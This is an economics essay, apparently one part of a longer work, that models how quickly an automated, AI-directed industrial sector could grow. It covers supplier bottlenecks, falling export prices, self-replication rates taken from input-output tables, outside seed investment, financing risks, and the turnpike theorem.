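### Signs that suppliers are falling behind

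Elasticities are hard to measure during a boom. It is easier to watch for rising prices, long queues, capacity sold in advance, and cutbacks by other customers.

A price rise is easier to interpret alongside the quantity sold. In the third quarter of 2026, the average price of flash memory rose by about 16% from the quarter before, while shipments grew by only 6%. If shipments had grown by 50%, the same price rise would have looked like a healthy incentive to expand. The price level also matters. TechRadar noted that one benchmark flash price held steady in October after 21 months of increases, but buyers get no relief if it stays at several times its old level. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028.

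Queues form where prices can't rise freely. Han (2026) reported in July that customers were waiting longer for DRAM, in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*. Long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchases, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). An average price that includes these contracts understates what a new customer would pay, so the better test is the price and delivery date offered to a buyer with no contract.

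Advance sales give the earliest warning that suppliers may fall behind, because they show how much the sector will take before factories have made it. They can also help supply grow, since several years of guaranteed orders give a supplier more reason to build a factory. It therefore matters whether a contract pays for new capacity or only reserves existing capacity. In 2026 the contracts did not cover everything AI companies wanted, and North American cloud companies ordered more server memory even after they had finished negotiating multi-year deals.

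Cutbacks by other customers are very hard to notice while the sector is small. In the example with a 1% share, doubling the sector's purchases makes everyone else buy only 0.6% fewer gears. When the sector takes half of the market, the cutbacks can reach even its own suppliers. Samsung, the largest maker of DRAM, earned a record operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, while its phone division reported an operating loss.

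## Testing whether outside buyers can take the output

In any year, an AI-directed sector's spending on outside goods, such as chips and gears, can't exceed what it earns from selling to outsiders plus what they lend to it or invest in it. It can cut that spending by making more of its own inputs, but until it does, its growth depends on customers as much as on suppliers.

The robot maker in the earlier example sold 800 robots at $100,000 each and spent the $80 million on inputs. Suppose it doubles its sales to 1,600 robots but has to cut the price to $60,000 to find enough customers. It then earns $96 million, which buys only 20% more inputs even though it is making twice as many robots.

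### When selling more brings in less

If human-run firms make the same product, the sector can expand partly by taking their customers. The elasticity formula for purchases therefore has a counterpart for sales. Suppose the sector supplies a share s of the world's steel and human-run mills supply the rest. If a 1% price cut makes customers buy b% more steel and the mills produce a% less, the sector's own sales rise by this percentage:

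demand elasticity facing the sector = (b + (1 − s)a) / s

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the elasticity is 50 at a 1% share, so the sector can double its sales with a price cut of about 2%. At a 50% share, the elasticity is 0.8, so a 1% price cut raises sales by only 0.8% and the sector's revenue falls. Price cuts start to reduce revenue at a share of about 42%.

The result depends heavily on b. If b is above 1, the elasticity stays above 1 at every share, and selling more always raises revenue. Once the sector has displaced most of its human-run rivals, its revenue can keep growing only if a 1% price cut leads customers to buy over 1% more.

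### Growth that lowers its own export prices

In Ventura's earlier models, a small region could accumulate capital with hardly any fall in its return because it sold the same goods as everyone else at world prices. In Acemoglu and Ventura's *The World Income Distribution* (2002), each country instead makes its own products, which buyers see as imperfect substitutes for other countries' products.

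The model contains very many countries, each too small to affect world income. In the basic version, capital is the only factor of production, and one unit of capital makes one unit of a product. Doubling a country's capital doubles its output, however much capital it already has, so a country cut off from trade could grow at a constant rate forever. This resembles a sector in which machines build machines without human labour.

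Trade changes this because building new capital takes imported parts as well as domestic capital. Three equations describe what happens:

terms of trade: p = (μY/k)^(1/ε)

return on capital = φp^τ

growth of capital = φp^τ − ρ

Here k is the country's capital, Y is world income, and μ is the number of products the country makes. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which foreigners increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. τ is the share of imported parts in the cost of new capital, φ reflects how favourable the country's policies are to investment, and ρ is its people's impatience to consume.

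If a country accumulates capital faster than the rest of the world, k rises relative to Y. The country makes more of each of its products, and their price p falls. Each unit it exports then buys fewer of the imported parts that new capital requires, so the return on capital falls and accumulation slows. Other countries get cheaper imports and a bigger customer for their own products, which raises their returns. This continues until every country grows at the same rate. A country that saves more ends up permanently richer than the others but doesn't keep growing faster.

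Even a small amount of trade is enough to bring the country's growth down to the world rate. When τ is small, the return barely responds to the terms of trade, but they keep worsening for as long as the country outgrows the world, and eventually even p^0.01 becomes small enough. The link between the two growth rates disappears only if τ is zero.

Countries in Acemoglu and Ventura's model are as small as the one in Whitney's example, but they can move prices because each is the only seller of its own products. Whitney's country sold barley, which farmers everywhere grow. Ourens (2017), in *Uneven growth in the extensive margin*, repeated and extended Acemoglu and Ventura's statistical analysis and found that the effect of growth on the terms of trade does not depend on the size of the economy.

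An AI-directed sector that sells ordinary steel can expand a long way before the price falls. If it sells a humanoid robot that nobody else makes, it has to cut the price or attract buyers some other way from the first expansion onwards. A single organisation running the sector could hold back sales to keep the price up, but competing firms within the sector would find that harder.

### The evidence from 79 countries

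A simple comparison across countries shows no relationship between growth and changes in the terms of trade. That doesn't refute the model, because growth has several causes. When a country develops a product the whole world wants, its income and export prices both rise, which can hide the price falls that come from accumulating capital.

Acemoglu and Ventura therefore tried to isolate the growth that comes from accumulating capital. They used each country's income in 1965 to predict its growth from 1965 to 1985, because among countries with similar schooling and life expectancy, those that start out poorer tend to accumulate capital faster. They then tested whether the predicted growth was associated with a change in the country's terms of trade, allowing for the effect of high oil prices on members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

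Across 79 countries, each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with terms of trade worsening by about 0.6 percentage points a year. The terms of trade typically did worse in South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and the Philippines than in Mexico, France and Switzerland, which had started out richer relative to their schooling and health. The 0.6 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.265 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 1.1. Without the oil exporters, the estimate is almost the same but no longer significant at the 5% level.

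The method assumes that a country's starting income affects its terms of trade only through growth. That may be false, because poorer countries may also have been catching up in technology, which would tend to improve their terms of trade. Acemoglu and Ventura point out that the true effect of accumulation would then be larger than their estimate.

If the ratio of 0.6 held for a sector that doubled its sales volume every year, its prices would fall by 34% a year relative to the prices of its inputs. Its revenue, measured by what it could buy, would grow by 32% a year (2 × 2^−0.6 = 1.32). After ten years the sector would sell about 1,000 times as many goods but earn only 16 times as much.

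This calculation treats the growth in the regression as growth in volume. In Acemoglu and Ventura's equation, it is growth in income, which already reflects the fall in prices. With growth in income, the same estimate implies that ε is about 2.6, so a sector that doubled its sales volume would increase its revenue by 53%. The statistical uncertainty matters even more. If the growth is treated as volume, revenue falls by 8% a year at one end of the confidence interval and rises by 90% a year at the other.

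All of these figures are far outside the data. At catch-up growth of 7% a year, customers have about ten years, rather than one year, to find uses for a doubling of output.

### Size and the need for imports

Falling export prices slow the sector by an amount that depends on how much it imports. The table uses the model's equations with ε = 2.6 and holds outside income and the number of the sector's products constant.

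| Imported share of the cost of new capital | Fall in the return each time the sector's capital doubles | Return after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 9% |
| 30% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 3% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 97% |

An early AI-directed sector would buy most of its machinery and chips from outside, so it is probably closest to the first row. The second row uses 30%, which Acemoglu and Ventura take as a typical trade share for a rich country. In the last row, trade would still eventually slow the sector's growth to the world rate, but growth has barely slowed after ten doublings. A result about the very long run is therefore weak evidence of how fast a sector that imports almost nothing could grow for a decade.

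The model also assumes that producers can economise on whatever becomes expensive, which keeps the share of spending on imports constant. The sector might not be able to do that. Suppose it exports 10% of its output to pay for chips, and every robot needs a fixed number of chips. When output doubles, the sector needs twice as many chips, and so twice the export revenue. If doubling the volume of exports raises revenue by only 32%, the sector has to export 5.7 times as much to double its revenue. The share of output it has to export rises to 28% after output doubles once and 80% after it doubles twice, and a third doubling is impossible. If doubling the volume of exports raises revenue by 53% instead, the sector can double its output five times but not six.

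One practical test is whether the sector has to export a growing share of its output to pay for its imports. A rising share means that the prices of its output are falling faster than it is replacing imports. If the share is falling, weak outside demand is becoming less of a threat to growth. Totals can hide a dependence on imported chips, so analysts should check each essential input separately.

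Acemoglu and Ventura's assumption that each country is negligible no longer holds when the sector becomes a large part of the world economy. World income then includes much of the sector's own income, and many of the goods the sector buys are its own products. If those products become cheap, many of its inputs become cheap too. Suppose the sector and the outside economy have equal capital, each makes half of the world's products, and imported parts make up the 30% share in the table. If the sector then grew without limit while the outside economy stayed the same size, the sector's return on capital would fall by only 12% in total. This result requires ε to be above 1, so that the sector can replace outside products with its own.

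In the original model, an unusually fast-growing country would also raise the others to a higher common growth rate, because they need only capital to keep pace. A human-run outside economy would run short of workers, so the goods that only it could make would probably become very expensive.

When the need for imports falls to zero, export prices no longer affect growth. In Acemoglu and Ventura's account of this case, as the traded share approaches zero, the return stops depending on the terms of trade and diminishing returns disappear. Binder's fully automated sector is the same case, so it could keep growing without outside customers.

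### Selling new kinds of goods

The main reply to Acemoglu and Ventura is that fast-growing economies don't just sell more of the same goods. The economist Paul Krugman made this argument in his 1989 paper *Differences in Income Elasticities and Trends in Real Exchange Rates*. The income elasticity of demand for a country's exports is the percentage by which foreigners buy more of them when their own incomes rise by 1%. This elasticity seemed to be high for fast-growing countries, and Krugman's explanation was that growth itself had widened the range of goods they sold. One of his cases, as Ourens recounts, was Japan, which grew quickly from 1955 to 1965 without its terms of trade worsening.

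The equation for the terms of trade allows for this reply. If a country doubles both its capital k and the number of its products μ, it makes the same amount of each product as before, and p stays the same. The reply therefore depends on whether the number of products grows in step with output.

In *Productive Capacity, Product Varieties, and the Elasticities Approach to the Trade Balance*, Gagnon (2003) found strong support for Krugman's model in American imports from different countries. In *Growth-Led Exports*, Gagnon later ran a test very similar to Acemoglu and Ventura's on 45 countries from 1960 to 2004. Faster growth in income per head had essentially no effect on the terms of trade, with an estimated improvement of 0.045 points for each point of growth and a standard error of 0.146. The estimates were also close to zero for manufacturing and service exporters alone and for industrial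 countries alone.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. In the overlap, one point of extra growth worsens the terms of trade by 0.08 to 0.24 points. At those ratios, if a sector doubled its sales volume, its revenue would rise by roughly 70% to 90%. That seems a better guess than 32%, although it too extrapolates far beyond the data.

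China provides evidence on the other side. Amiti and Freund (2010), in *The Anatomy of China's Export Growth*, found that most of the growth in Chinese exports between 1997 and 2005 came from products that China already exported. Among product codes that existed for the whole period, new products accounted for only about 3% of the growth in exports to the United States. Including codes that officials had added or dropped raises this to 17%, but that overstates the share because some existing products were only reclassified. Cherry tomatoes, for instance, looked like a new product when they got a code separate from other tomatoes. The 3% is a lower bound because it leaves out genuinely new products that needed new codes, such as the digital camera. Neither figure includes new models of existing products.

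The prices of Chinese manufactured goods sold to the United States fell by 12% over those eight years, while the prices of the same kinds of goods from other countries rose by 3%. Chinese prices therefore fell by about 15% relative to the others, while American imports from China roughly tripled after inflation. If the ratio of 0.6 applied to export sales, a tripling would have cut relative prices by nearly half. The comparison is loose, because the ratio describes the growth of whole economies, and Amiti and Freund note that productivity, profit margins and exchange rates could also explain the fall in prices. Still, China seems to have greatly expanded its exports of existing products with a moderate fall in their prices.

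Price cuts don't always bring in many customers. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, reported that Chinese firms sharply cut their export prices in 2024, yet their export volumes did not pull ahead of those of East Asian rivals. Several AI-directed sectors selling the same goods could face a similar problem, since they would compete for the same customers.

An AI-directed sector may be able to create new products more easily than any country has. In another version of Acemoglu and Ventura's model, countries choose how many products to make. Launching a product takes a fixed amount of labour, and wages rise in proportion to national income, so a country can't afford more products as it grows richer. Its export prices still fall as it accumulates capital. But a sector whose designers are AI systems can multiply its designers along with its factories. If the cost of a new product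 didn't rise with the sector's income, the main reason for a fixed product range would disappear. Some products would still need testing by people or approval from regulators, and those costs could rise.

New products help less as the sector grows. Suppose customers divide their spending equally among all products. If the sector makes 1% of those products and doubles its range, its revenue nearly doubles. If it makes half of them, doubling its range raises its share to two-thirds, so its revenue grows by only a third. Gagnon's equation for export demand has the same property, because demand rises with the exporter's share of world output, and that share can't exceed 100%.

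The sector's range of products also matters. Ourens found that the range of farm products grows more slowly than the range of other goods. Agricultural exporters have often had both slow growth and worsening terms of trade, the opposite of what Acemoglu and Ventura's mechanism predicts. Ourens explains that customers prefer variety, so they spend a growing share of their money in the industries that offer more new products. A sector that sold mainly steel and standard parts might have the same difficulty as a farm exporter, however quickly it cut its costs.

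The sector's sales also depend on how easily its goods can replace what people make. In the models Ourens reviews, the faster-growing industry gains a larger share of spending if its products are good substitutes for those of the slower one. If they are poor substitutes, its prices fall by more than its sales rise, and its share shrinks. Binder expects human services to become expensive relative to manufactured goods, and suggests people may still want humans to sing or look after their children. A family that saves money on appliances might spend it on a babysitter, and the sector would gain no extra revenue from that spending.

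### Wanting goods and being able to pay for them

People could use far more than the world produces today. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The estimate excludes things that only cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

A sector that started with 1% of today's physical output would need fewer than seven doublings to match an outside economy that stayed the same size, but about ten to produce ten times today's total. So it would stop being small well before it had satisfied everyone's material wants.

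People who want goods are customers only if they have something to offer in return. Suppose a poor household can spend $500 a year on the sector's products. If prices fall by 90%, the household can buy ten times as much, which may improve its life enormously, but the sector still earns $500. Cheaper production can therefore meet a huge unmet want without giving the sector any more money to buy chips.

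The first customers would probably be employers, who have much more to spend. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. A year of its work is worth about $260,000, so employers would be willing to pay far more than $30,000 for an early robot. As robots became common, competition would push the price of their work down towards its cost. Workers who lost their jobs would also have less to spend on the sector's other products, unless they found new work or another source of income.

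That income could come from the sector itself, through dividends or taxes, but then its sales would not pay for imports. Suppose the sector pays $1 billion in taxes, and a government gives the money to households, which spend it all on the sector's goods. The sector gets its $1 billion back in exchange for the goods. This may be a good way to share the output, but it leaves the sector with no more money for chips than before. To pay for imports, the sector needs customers whose money comes from somewhere else, such as wages from human-run firms or the sale of minerals.

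The outside economy's income therefore limits these sales. The IMF puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion, so customers who spent a tenth of their income on the sector's goods would spend about $12.6 trillion a year. The robot maker that began with sales of $80 million could double its revenue about 17 times before reaching that sum. But its customers buy a million robots a year, which at $100,000 each come to only $100 billion, enough for about ten doublings. The other seven would require a much larger robot market or sales of other products.

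## Calculating when the sector can supply its own growth

A sector that builds its own machines doesn't have to sell goods to pay for them. How soon it gets most of its new capacity this way depends on how fast its machines can build more machines and on how much the outside economy contributes in the meantime.

### How fast machines can reproduce

Binder estimates the speed of reproduction from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That forecast covered one product over five years, so it only modestly supports a calculation about an economy that doubles every year.

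From these tables Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. It is named after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to find it. For example, an economy might have a machine works that uses 100 machines to make 100 new ones a year, and a steelworks that uses another 50 to supply it. If 15 of the 150 machines wear out each year, 85 of the new ones are left for expansion, and the economy grows at 85/150, or about 0.57 a year. To sustain that rate, the owners must send two-thirds of the new machines to the machine works and one-third to the steelworks, so that the machine works doesn't run short of steel.

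*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind Binder's essay, does the same for 398 American industries, with robots and data centres in place of workers. The equation is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the annual output of every industry. Ax is what production uses up, such as the steel that goes into cars, and Dx replaces worn-out capital. Bx is the equipment and buildings the industries need to produce x, so gBx is the yearly addition that lets everything grow at rate g. Households and foreign buyers get nothing. Only one set of proportions lets every industry grow at the same rate, and g is then the von Neumann growth rate.

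In those proportions, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Robots and data centres together account for about 2%. Binder concludes that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not affect growth significantly. By the series' own figures, however, a tenfold rise cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 a year if equipment is used as much as it is now.

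These rates compound continuously. At 0.56 a year, output doubles in ln 2/0.56 = 1.2 years and grows by 75% in one year. The table shows how the estimate changes with equipment's running hours and other assumptions. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Equipment used as now | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
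| Mining costs more, and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and structures six months | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume roughly half of net output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder's 20-month doubling time is for an economy that reinvests half its output. Halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, so the same economy would grow at a rate of about 0.83 a year if it reinvested everything. That is close to the rate of 0.79 for round-the-clock operation. With half of output reinvested, round-the-clock operation would give a doubling time of 21 months, while today's use of equipment would give 30 months.

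All these figures hold production methods fixed, which probably makes them too low. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the methods change without any new technology. Firms stop building offices, for example, and choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They also return to some older American methods that used more workers and less equipment, because robots make labour cheap. The central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The evidence for some of these changes is much weaker than for others. An automated mine can plausibly do without offices, but it is harder to know how flimsy its machines can be.

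A simpler calculation gives a lower rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine automated factories that can copy themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their time doing so. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, a rate of 0.28 a year. The calculations below use 0.6, close to the 0.59 in the table, but any value from about 0.3 to 2 is defensible.

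### Adding investment from outside

A reproducing sector needs some capital to start with. The second part of Binder's series has a simple model of how outsiders could provide it. Let K be the value of the sector's capital and Y the annual output of the outside economy, which stays constant. The sector reinvests everything, so its own production adds gK a year. Outsiders add a fraction f of their output as seed investment:

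dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing, the solution is:

K(t) = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose the outside economy produces $100 trillion a year and invests 1% of it in the sector. At g = 0.6, the sector has $1.4 trillion of capital after one year and $32 trillion after five, of which outsiders have contributed $5 trillion.

Binder uses the model to calculate the date of output parity. Comparing the sector's output with the outside economy's requires a capital-output ratio, c, the dollars of capital behind each dollar of annual output. If the sector has the same ratio as the outside economy, parity comes when K = cY, and so at:

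t = (1/g) ln(1 + gc/f)

With g = 0.6 and c = 3, roughly the American ratio, this gives 4.5 years when f is 13% and 12.5 years when f is 0.1%. Binder's own results are about 5 and 12 years. The seed investment is 130 times smaller in the second case, but the wait is less than three times as long because growth compounds. A tenfold cut in f adds at most 3.8 years.

### The date and size of the self-supply point

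Binder doesn't calculate the self-supply point, but it follows from the same equation. The sector's reinvested output is gK, so the sector reaches the point when gK = fY. Substituting the solution for K gives e^(gt) − 1 = 1, and therefore:

t = ln 2/g

This is the time the sector's capital would take to double without any help. At g = 0.6 it is 1.2 years. It does not depend on f, because doubling the seed investment doubles both the sector's size at every date and the amount the sector has to match.

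The sector's size at that moment, however, depends entirely on f. Its net output equals 13% of outside output if outsiders invest 13%, and 0.1% if they invest 0.1%. A sector whose output is 1% of the outside economy's could therefore be well past the self-supply point or far short of it, depending on the seed investment.

The result assumes that outsiders invest at a constant rate from the first day, but they would probably start small and invest more over time. If seed investment grew by 87% a year, as hyperscaler spending did in 2026, the sector would take 1.7 years to catch up at g = 0.6. By then seed investment would have nearly tripled, so a sector that began with 1% of outside output would reach self-supply at about 3%.

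Delays in bringing new capital into use also slow growth. The third part of the series gives a formula for a single industry in which each dollar of capital produces *a* dollars of new capital per year, but new capital takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a*·e^(−*g*τ). If *a* is 0.79, a six-month delay reduces growth to 0.59 per year and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.37. With the two-year delay, doubling *a* would raise growth only to 0.54.

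The sector's first machines also arrive late. If a = 0.79 and everything, including the seed investment, takes six months to arrive, the sector can supply its own growth 1.6 years after the first order. That is still early, but it would take much longer if the first plants took as long to build as ordinary factories do in most Western countries.

### Recalculating output parity

Binder's formula for parity applies today's capital-output ratio to a sector that could not have that ratio. If a sector reinvests all its net output and its capital grows at 0.6 a year, each dollar of capital must produce 60 cents of net output a year, so its capital-output ratio is 1/0.6, or 1.67. By the time its capital reached three times the outside economy's output, the sector would be producing 1.8 times as much as the outside economy.

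The difference is reasonable because the American capital stock includes houses, shops and offices, which last a long time and produce little that a factory can use. A sector devoted to reproducing itself would build hardly any of them.

With the lower ratio, parity comes when gK = Y, and so at t = (1/g) ln(1 + 1/f). This brings it forward by about a year in each case:

| Seed investment, as a share of outside output | Sector's net output at self-supply, as a share of outside output | Time to self-supply | Time to parity, ratio of 3 | Time to parity, ratio of 1.67 |
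|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 1.2 years | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 1% | 1.2 years | 8.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2 years | 12.5 years | 11.5 years |

GDP includes the production that replaces worn-out capital, but net output does not. If a tenth of the sector's capital wore out every year, each dollar of capital would produce 70 cents of gross output. At f = 1%, the sector would then match the outside economy's GDP about three months earlier than the last column shows.

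The growth rate affects the result more than either correction does. The sector can supply its own growth after 2.2 years if it grows at 0.32 a year, which is the table's rate for round-the-clock operation when people consume roughly half of net output. At 1.5 a year, in the middle of the range for improved methods, it takes less than six months.

### Fixed prices and interchangeable goods

The model also holds prices fixed, although a large sector would raise the prices of machinery and construction. If those prices doubled from the start, the same money would buy half as many goods, which is equivalent to halving f. Parity would come a little over a year later. The date of self-supply would not change, but the sector would be half as large on that date.

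A more serious weakness is that the model has only one kind of good. A dollar of the sector's steel can replace a dollar of imported chips, so the sector never runs short of any particular good. Suppose instead that a share m of the cost of every new plant is spent on outside goods that the sector can't make. Then even if outsiders supply only those goods, the sector's total investment can't exceed fY/m.

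The sector reaches this limit after ln(1/m)/g years. At g = 0.6, that is 2.7 years if m is 20% and 5.0 years if m is 5%. From then on, the sector adds the same amount of capital every year instead of compounding. With seed investment at 1% of outside output and m at 5%, compounding stops when the sector's net output reaches 19% of outside output. Comparing only totals would put the self-supply point nearly four years earlier.

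The sector could overcome the limit by learning to make the goods it lacks, or by selling some of its surplus to buy more of them. In Binder's model it sells nothing. A sector that relied on sales would again need customers, and export prices that stayed high enough to pay for the chips.

The self-supply point is therefore a useful lower limit on how long the sector depends on outsiders only if the missing inputs make up less than half the cost of new capital. With a larger share, the sector runs short before reaching that point. Whether it could survive on its own depends on the hardest input to replace, which a calculation with a single kind of good cannot identify.

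### How much outsiders could put in

Binder treats 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit on f for the United States because that is what the country spends on physical capital. Most of the rest of the economy produces consumer goods and services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, that an automated steelworks cannot use. Spending more on the sector would not quickly convert the people and equipment behind those services to making machine tools.

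Even 13% looks very high. It would leave no new houses, delivery vans or factory equipment for anyone else, not even to replace what wears out. If 5% of the outside economy's capital wore out each year without being replaced, about a fifth would be gone within 4.5 years. The outside economy's output would presumably fall, but the model holds Y constant. House builders would also have to switch to building factories, which some could do more easily than others.

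The limit could rise, though. Binder expects idle and underused factories to increase production once machinery becomes more profitable to make. The United States could also import machinery, so a sector based there could receive more than 13% of American GDP. The world can't import, but it invests about 26% of its output, according to the IMF. This suggests that some other countries already devote more of their economies to capital goods. If f could reach 26%, parity would come after 2.6 years instead of 3.6.

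The $1 trillion AI buildout of 2026 is 0.8% of world output, but data centres don't build more data centres, so the time to parity in Binder's model does not start with it. If outsiders spent the same amount on machines that could build more machines, parity would take about eight years at g = 0.6. Raising the amount to 13% of world output, or $16.4 trillion a year, would shorten that by about four and a half years. It would also raise the sector's output at the point where it can supply its own growth from $1 trillion to $16.4 trillion.

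### Whether investors would supply it

Like Binder, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how quickly a robot pays for itself. Theirs costs $100,000, does work worth $250,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so the payback takes less than six months. At such returns, they expect outside capital to pour into robot production until the market saturates. At least at first, the sector's growth would then be limited by how fast factories could build robots rather than by its own income.

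By these figures, saturation could be a long way off. The value of a robot's work would have to fall by 86%, to $35,000 a year, before the return on a $100,000 robot dropped to 10%. But investors would bid up the price of robots while robots were scarce. Even at $500,000, a robot would pay for itself in a little over two years if the value of its work had not yet fallen, and much of the gain would go to whoever already owned the robot factories.

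In Binder's model, f measures goods at fixed prices. More finance therefore increases seed investment only if suppliers produce more or other customers buy less than they otherwise would have.

Investors would also care about the price of the machines they own. At g = 0.6, a sector's capital grows 1.82-fold in a year. If the price of machines fell by 45% in that year, the larger stock would be worth about the same as the original one. Output could therefore grow very fast while investors earned little, and they might stop contributing even though another dollar of machinery would still speed up the sector's growth. Governments that wanted the output itself, such as weapons, might continue whatever the financial return.

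The AI buildout already requires enough financing to worry central banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread. It adds, cautiously, that AI investment may be raising real (after-inflation) interest rates worldwide. Higher energy prices and government debt have also raised borrowing costs.

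The Bank expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, which implies a total of roughly $3.8 trillion. If bonds paid for the same proportion of a $16.4 trillion buildout, the borrowers would have to issue about $5 trillion a year, which is more than that entire market, so they would need other sources of money as well.

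AI companies have already begun to look for outside funding. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. Just over half is expected to come from outside the companies' own funds, including $800 billion from private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

Higher interest rates wouldn't necessarily stop an automated sector from growing. A project that pays for itself in six months can afford to borrow at 20%, while a family buying a house probably can't. High rates would make other people postpone building projects, which would free construction workers and materials for the sector. This is one way f could rise, although it would hurt the people who had to wait and might lead governments to intervene.

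A sudden loss of confidence could do more damage. The Bank reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero models a speculative boom that funds AI capital. In his model, if investors install enough capital before they discover they were too optimistic, the economy settles in a state with more capital and a lower long-run interest rate. If they discover it before then, the transition fails, even if the technology works.

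Binder's equation has no such threshold, because any amount of capital keeps compounding. If outsiders invest 1% of their output each year and stop at the self-supply point, the sector still reaches parity after 8.8 years at g = 0.6, compared with 7.7 if they had continued. Caballero's result seems more realistic for a young sector. A half-built chip plant produces nothing, and a sector that still lacks an essential industry when outside investment stops can't compound unless it can sell its own goods to buy the ones it can't make.

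## Working through the changeover industry by industry

Investors who wanted to put 13% of American output into an automated sector might raise the money long before they could buy enough machines, because machinery makes up only about 1% of what American industry produces. Total output doesn't show this shortage, because it counts a dollar of restaurant meals the same as a dollar of machine tools, even though restaurants can't make machine tools.

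Binder therefore also modelled the changeover with 71 separate industries to estimate how fast production could shift towards machinery, metals and construction. The calculation starts from the present American economy and assumes that AI systems and robots can already do every job.

### Capacity, materials and a planner

The model uses a coarser version of the input-output tables from the last section, because a version with 398 industries would take too long to solve. Two conditions apply at every moment:

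capacity limit: x ≤ k

balance of materials: x ≥ Ax + Dk + B(dk/dt) + c

Here x lists each industry's output, and k lists each industry's capacity, the most its installed equipment can produce. As in the last section's equation, the terms with A, D and B cover what production uses up, replacements and new capacity, respectively. The last term, c, is everything that leaves the production system. For steel, the second condition means that the mills must make enough for other industries' daily use, replacement machines, new factories, households and foreign customers.

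In the main version of the model, c stays at today's consumption plus today's net exports (exports minus imports). Living standards stay the same, and all extra output goes into new capacity.

An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. The planner can leave a plant idle but can't take it apart for its materials.

In this model the whole country changes over at once, whereas the two-part model in the last section has a separate AI-directed sector that buys from outside. This model therefore fits a stage when the sector's orders are comparable with the machinery industry's total output, because a sector that needed only a thousandth of American machinery could buy it.

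### The turnpike theorem

The planner also needs a goal, such as the most electricity or the most shoes after ten years. Over a long enough period, the choice of goal hardly affects what the planner should do first. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, 90 in shoe factories and 10 in a machine works. Each machine in the works makes one new machine a year. A planner can install each new machine in either industry but can't move it afterwards, and wants as many machines as possible making shoes after six years. If the planner sends every new machine to the shoe factories, they gain 10 a year and end up with 150. If the planner instead keeps all the new machines in the works for five years, the works doubles every year, from 10 machines to 320. In the sixth year those 320 make 320 more for the shoe factories, which then have 410.

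A planner who wanted bicycles would spend the first five years exactly the same way. But with only one year to go, it would be better to send the new machines straight to the shoe factories.

The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow gave the theorem its name in 1958. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reproduces their comparison with a driver who can choose between minor roads and a fast highway. The highway is worth a detour at each end of a long journey, but the driver may not use it at all on a short one. For a growing economy, the highway is the mix of industries that allows the fastest possible steady growth, called the von Neumann growth rate. In the American tables, that mix is heavy in machinery and construction, which the machine works represents in the example.

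Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for a standard class of planning problems in which the turnpike is a fixed state. If the plan lasts T years, its distance from the turnpike at time t is at most a constant multiplied by

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν measures how quickly the best plan approaches the turnpike. With ν = 1 and a ten-year plan, this sum is 1 at the start and the end but only 0.013 in the middle. Binder's problem belongs to a different mathematical class, but its solution has the same shape. The planner's goal there is the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing proportions, so there is no detour at the end.

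The example also shows why growth is slow at first. If the works keeps all its new machines and grows smoothly, the total takes 3.5 years to double from 100 to 200 machines, because so few of them can make machines. The next doubling takes 1.5 years, and the one after that takes 1.2.

### Which industries hold up the rest

The 71-industry results follow the same pattern. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the four. They already make up a large part of the economy, so there is less room to redirect existing production, and new power plants need a lot of capital.

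| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple | Years until they reach eight times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, equipment used as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing replace workers, equipment used as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing replace workers, equipment runs round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

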